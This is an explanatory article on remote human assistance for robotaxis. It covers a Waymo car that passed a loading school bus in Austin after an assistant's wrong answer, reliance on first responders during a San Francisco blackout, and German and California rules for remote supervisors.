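Emergency workers had to wait for a human too. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

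### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks later, a remote assistant responded to a car's query in time but gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two side stop signs extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to wait.

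An empty Waymo car approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop signs were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB hasn't determined why the assistant got it wrong. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither explanation is convincing. The assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's staff need a licence. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question, so a picture a quarter of a second old would have shown much the same scene. The assistant may have misread the scene, perhaps because other drivers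 kept going past.

The more useful question is why one wrong answer was enough. Suppose the software was 95% sure that the bus was loading children, and that assistants give the wrong answer to such questions once in 100 times. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. No careful driver would pass a school bus at those odds. Even if the software had been only 50% sure, the answer would have left a 1% chance, which is still high when the alternative is to wait a minute or so.

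Asking a human is not always the safest choice when a car's software is uncertain, though engineers often treat it as the safe default. In Austin, the safe action was to stay put, which the car was already doing. Asking could save a short wait if the bus wasn't loading, but it could also lead the car to do something dangerous. The risks were nearly reversed in San Francisco, where the cars could usually cross a dark junction safely and caused trouble by waiting for permission.

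Before relying on a human, engineers need to know what the car will do while it waits for an answer and what happens if the answer is wrong. At a school bus, the software could let an assistant's answer make the car more cautious but never less. If a "No" from the assistant can let the car proceed, a second assistant could confirm it. The second check would be of limited help because both assistants would be looking at the same pictures and might make the same mistake.

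The assistant clearly had the power to affect what the car did, but seems to have lacked another of the four conditions for effective oversight, a good enough understanding of the scene.

### The recall and the new investigation

The assistant's mistake was one of many school bus violations, and software caused at least some of the others. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo found a software problem and updated its cars by 17 November. But the Austin school district told CBS News that it had counted 20 violations by 1 December, some after the update. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reports that Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses.

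In December Waymo reported the update to NHTSA as a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The mistake on East Oltorf Street happened a month later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another case in Austin on 25 March.

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency says most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

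Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and violations are cited only if someone notices them. The query should also establish what caused the later incidents. If assistants gave wrong answers in several of them, a better bus detector won't be enough, because the car on East Oltorf Street had stopped correctly.

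### Crews, tow trucks and firefighters

When remote assistance can't get a car moving, someone has to go to it. Waymo has its own roadside teams and pays towing companies, which handle breakdowns, dead batteries and open doors. Waymo told KQED that these crews retrieved 62 cars during the blackout (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

Crews are much harder to scale up than assistants. At one minute per request, an assistant can help 60 cars an hour. A crew that takes an hour to reach and move each car can help only one, and the events that strand many cars also tend to slow the crews.

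Police officers and firefighters are often closer than a roadside crew. In San Francisco, a firefighter who finds a robotaxi in the way first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that doesn't work, the firefighter talks to the company through the car's speaker and microphone, and the company tries to move the car remotely. If that fails, the company can release the controls so that the firefighter can drive the car away.

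Having a person at the scene move the car can be fairly quick when it works. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer at the shooting had to spend nearly a minute, with help from Waymo, switching off the driving system and driving the car into a parking garage. The whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to Waymo's account in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The ambulance found another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

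Nobody knows exactly how often first responders have to help a robotaxi. Waymo counted two cars that they had to move during the blackout, while the city's records show at least four. The city thinks even its own figure is too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to help. In a Redwood City case, the highway patrol had turned the other traffic around, but the robotaxi couldn't turn. A Waymo employee wanted the officers to drive it away and arrange transport for its passenger.

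San Francisco objects that this makes its emergency workers do a private company's job. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that they had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles, which we do not think is tenable". She was also concerned about the extra calls, which can make someone whose life is in danger wait longer for an answer.

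Waymo replied that it added the manual override because first responders asked for it and doesn't intend it to be the usual solution, according to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*. Its cars will try to move out of the way by themselves whenever they can. The company has also trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. Bilal Mahmood, one of the city's supervisors, pointed out that firefighters trained to move the cars still have to do that job.

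The two sides agree more on the principle than they appeared to in this exchange. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, in its summary of the hearing, Waymo agreed there was too much reliance on first responders. But the company wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies.

The override will matter more as robotaxis lose their steering wheels. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) points out that emergency workers have cleared many stalled cars by getting in and driving them. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so if neither its software nor its remote staff can move it, someone has to tow it.

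### Rules for remote staff

Most companies set their own standards for remote staff, and these vary a good deal. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's shifts typically include 7.5 hours of active work. Waymo lets its staff in the Philippines work with a Philippine driving licence, and Markey's office found no other company with a similar policy.

German law is more specific. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously but must respond to its signals, switch the system off when the car indicates this is necessary, and contact the passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance added requirements for training and technical qualifications, such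 as an engineering degree.

The Act also divides decisions between the car and the supervisor. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must first stop in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the information needed to judge it. If the supervisor chooses a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out.

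This arrangement is sensible for deciding when a car may break a traffic rule, because the person knows they are approving an exception. It might not have prevented the mistake in Austin. The assistant there was asked only whether the bus had active signals, not to approve an illegal manoeuvre, and the wrong answer made passing the bus appear legal. The German Act also doesn't limit how many cars one supervisor may look after, so a blackout could create a queue in Germany too.

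California's rules for driverless testing require a communication link between the car and a remote operator, a training programme for operators and the right class of driving licence. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed more detailed requirements that distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Most of Senate Bill 1246, which includes rules for remote drivers, won't apply until July 2028.

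The state has moved faster on emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has required companies to provide a phone line that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED. The law also lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message to keep its cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. During the blackout, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, the city sent Waymo similar messages about a fire, but a Waymo car was still blocking a nearby street at 5:43.

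The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders but not to requests from cars. A similar limit for cars would give companies a reason to plan for surges, and regulators could check compliance using the companies' logs. They would need to check the worst days of the year, since an annual average would hide an evening like 20 December.
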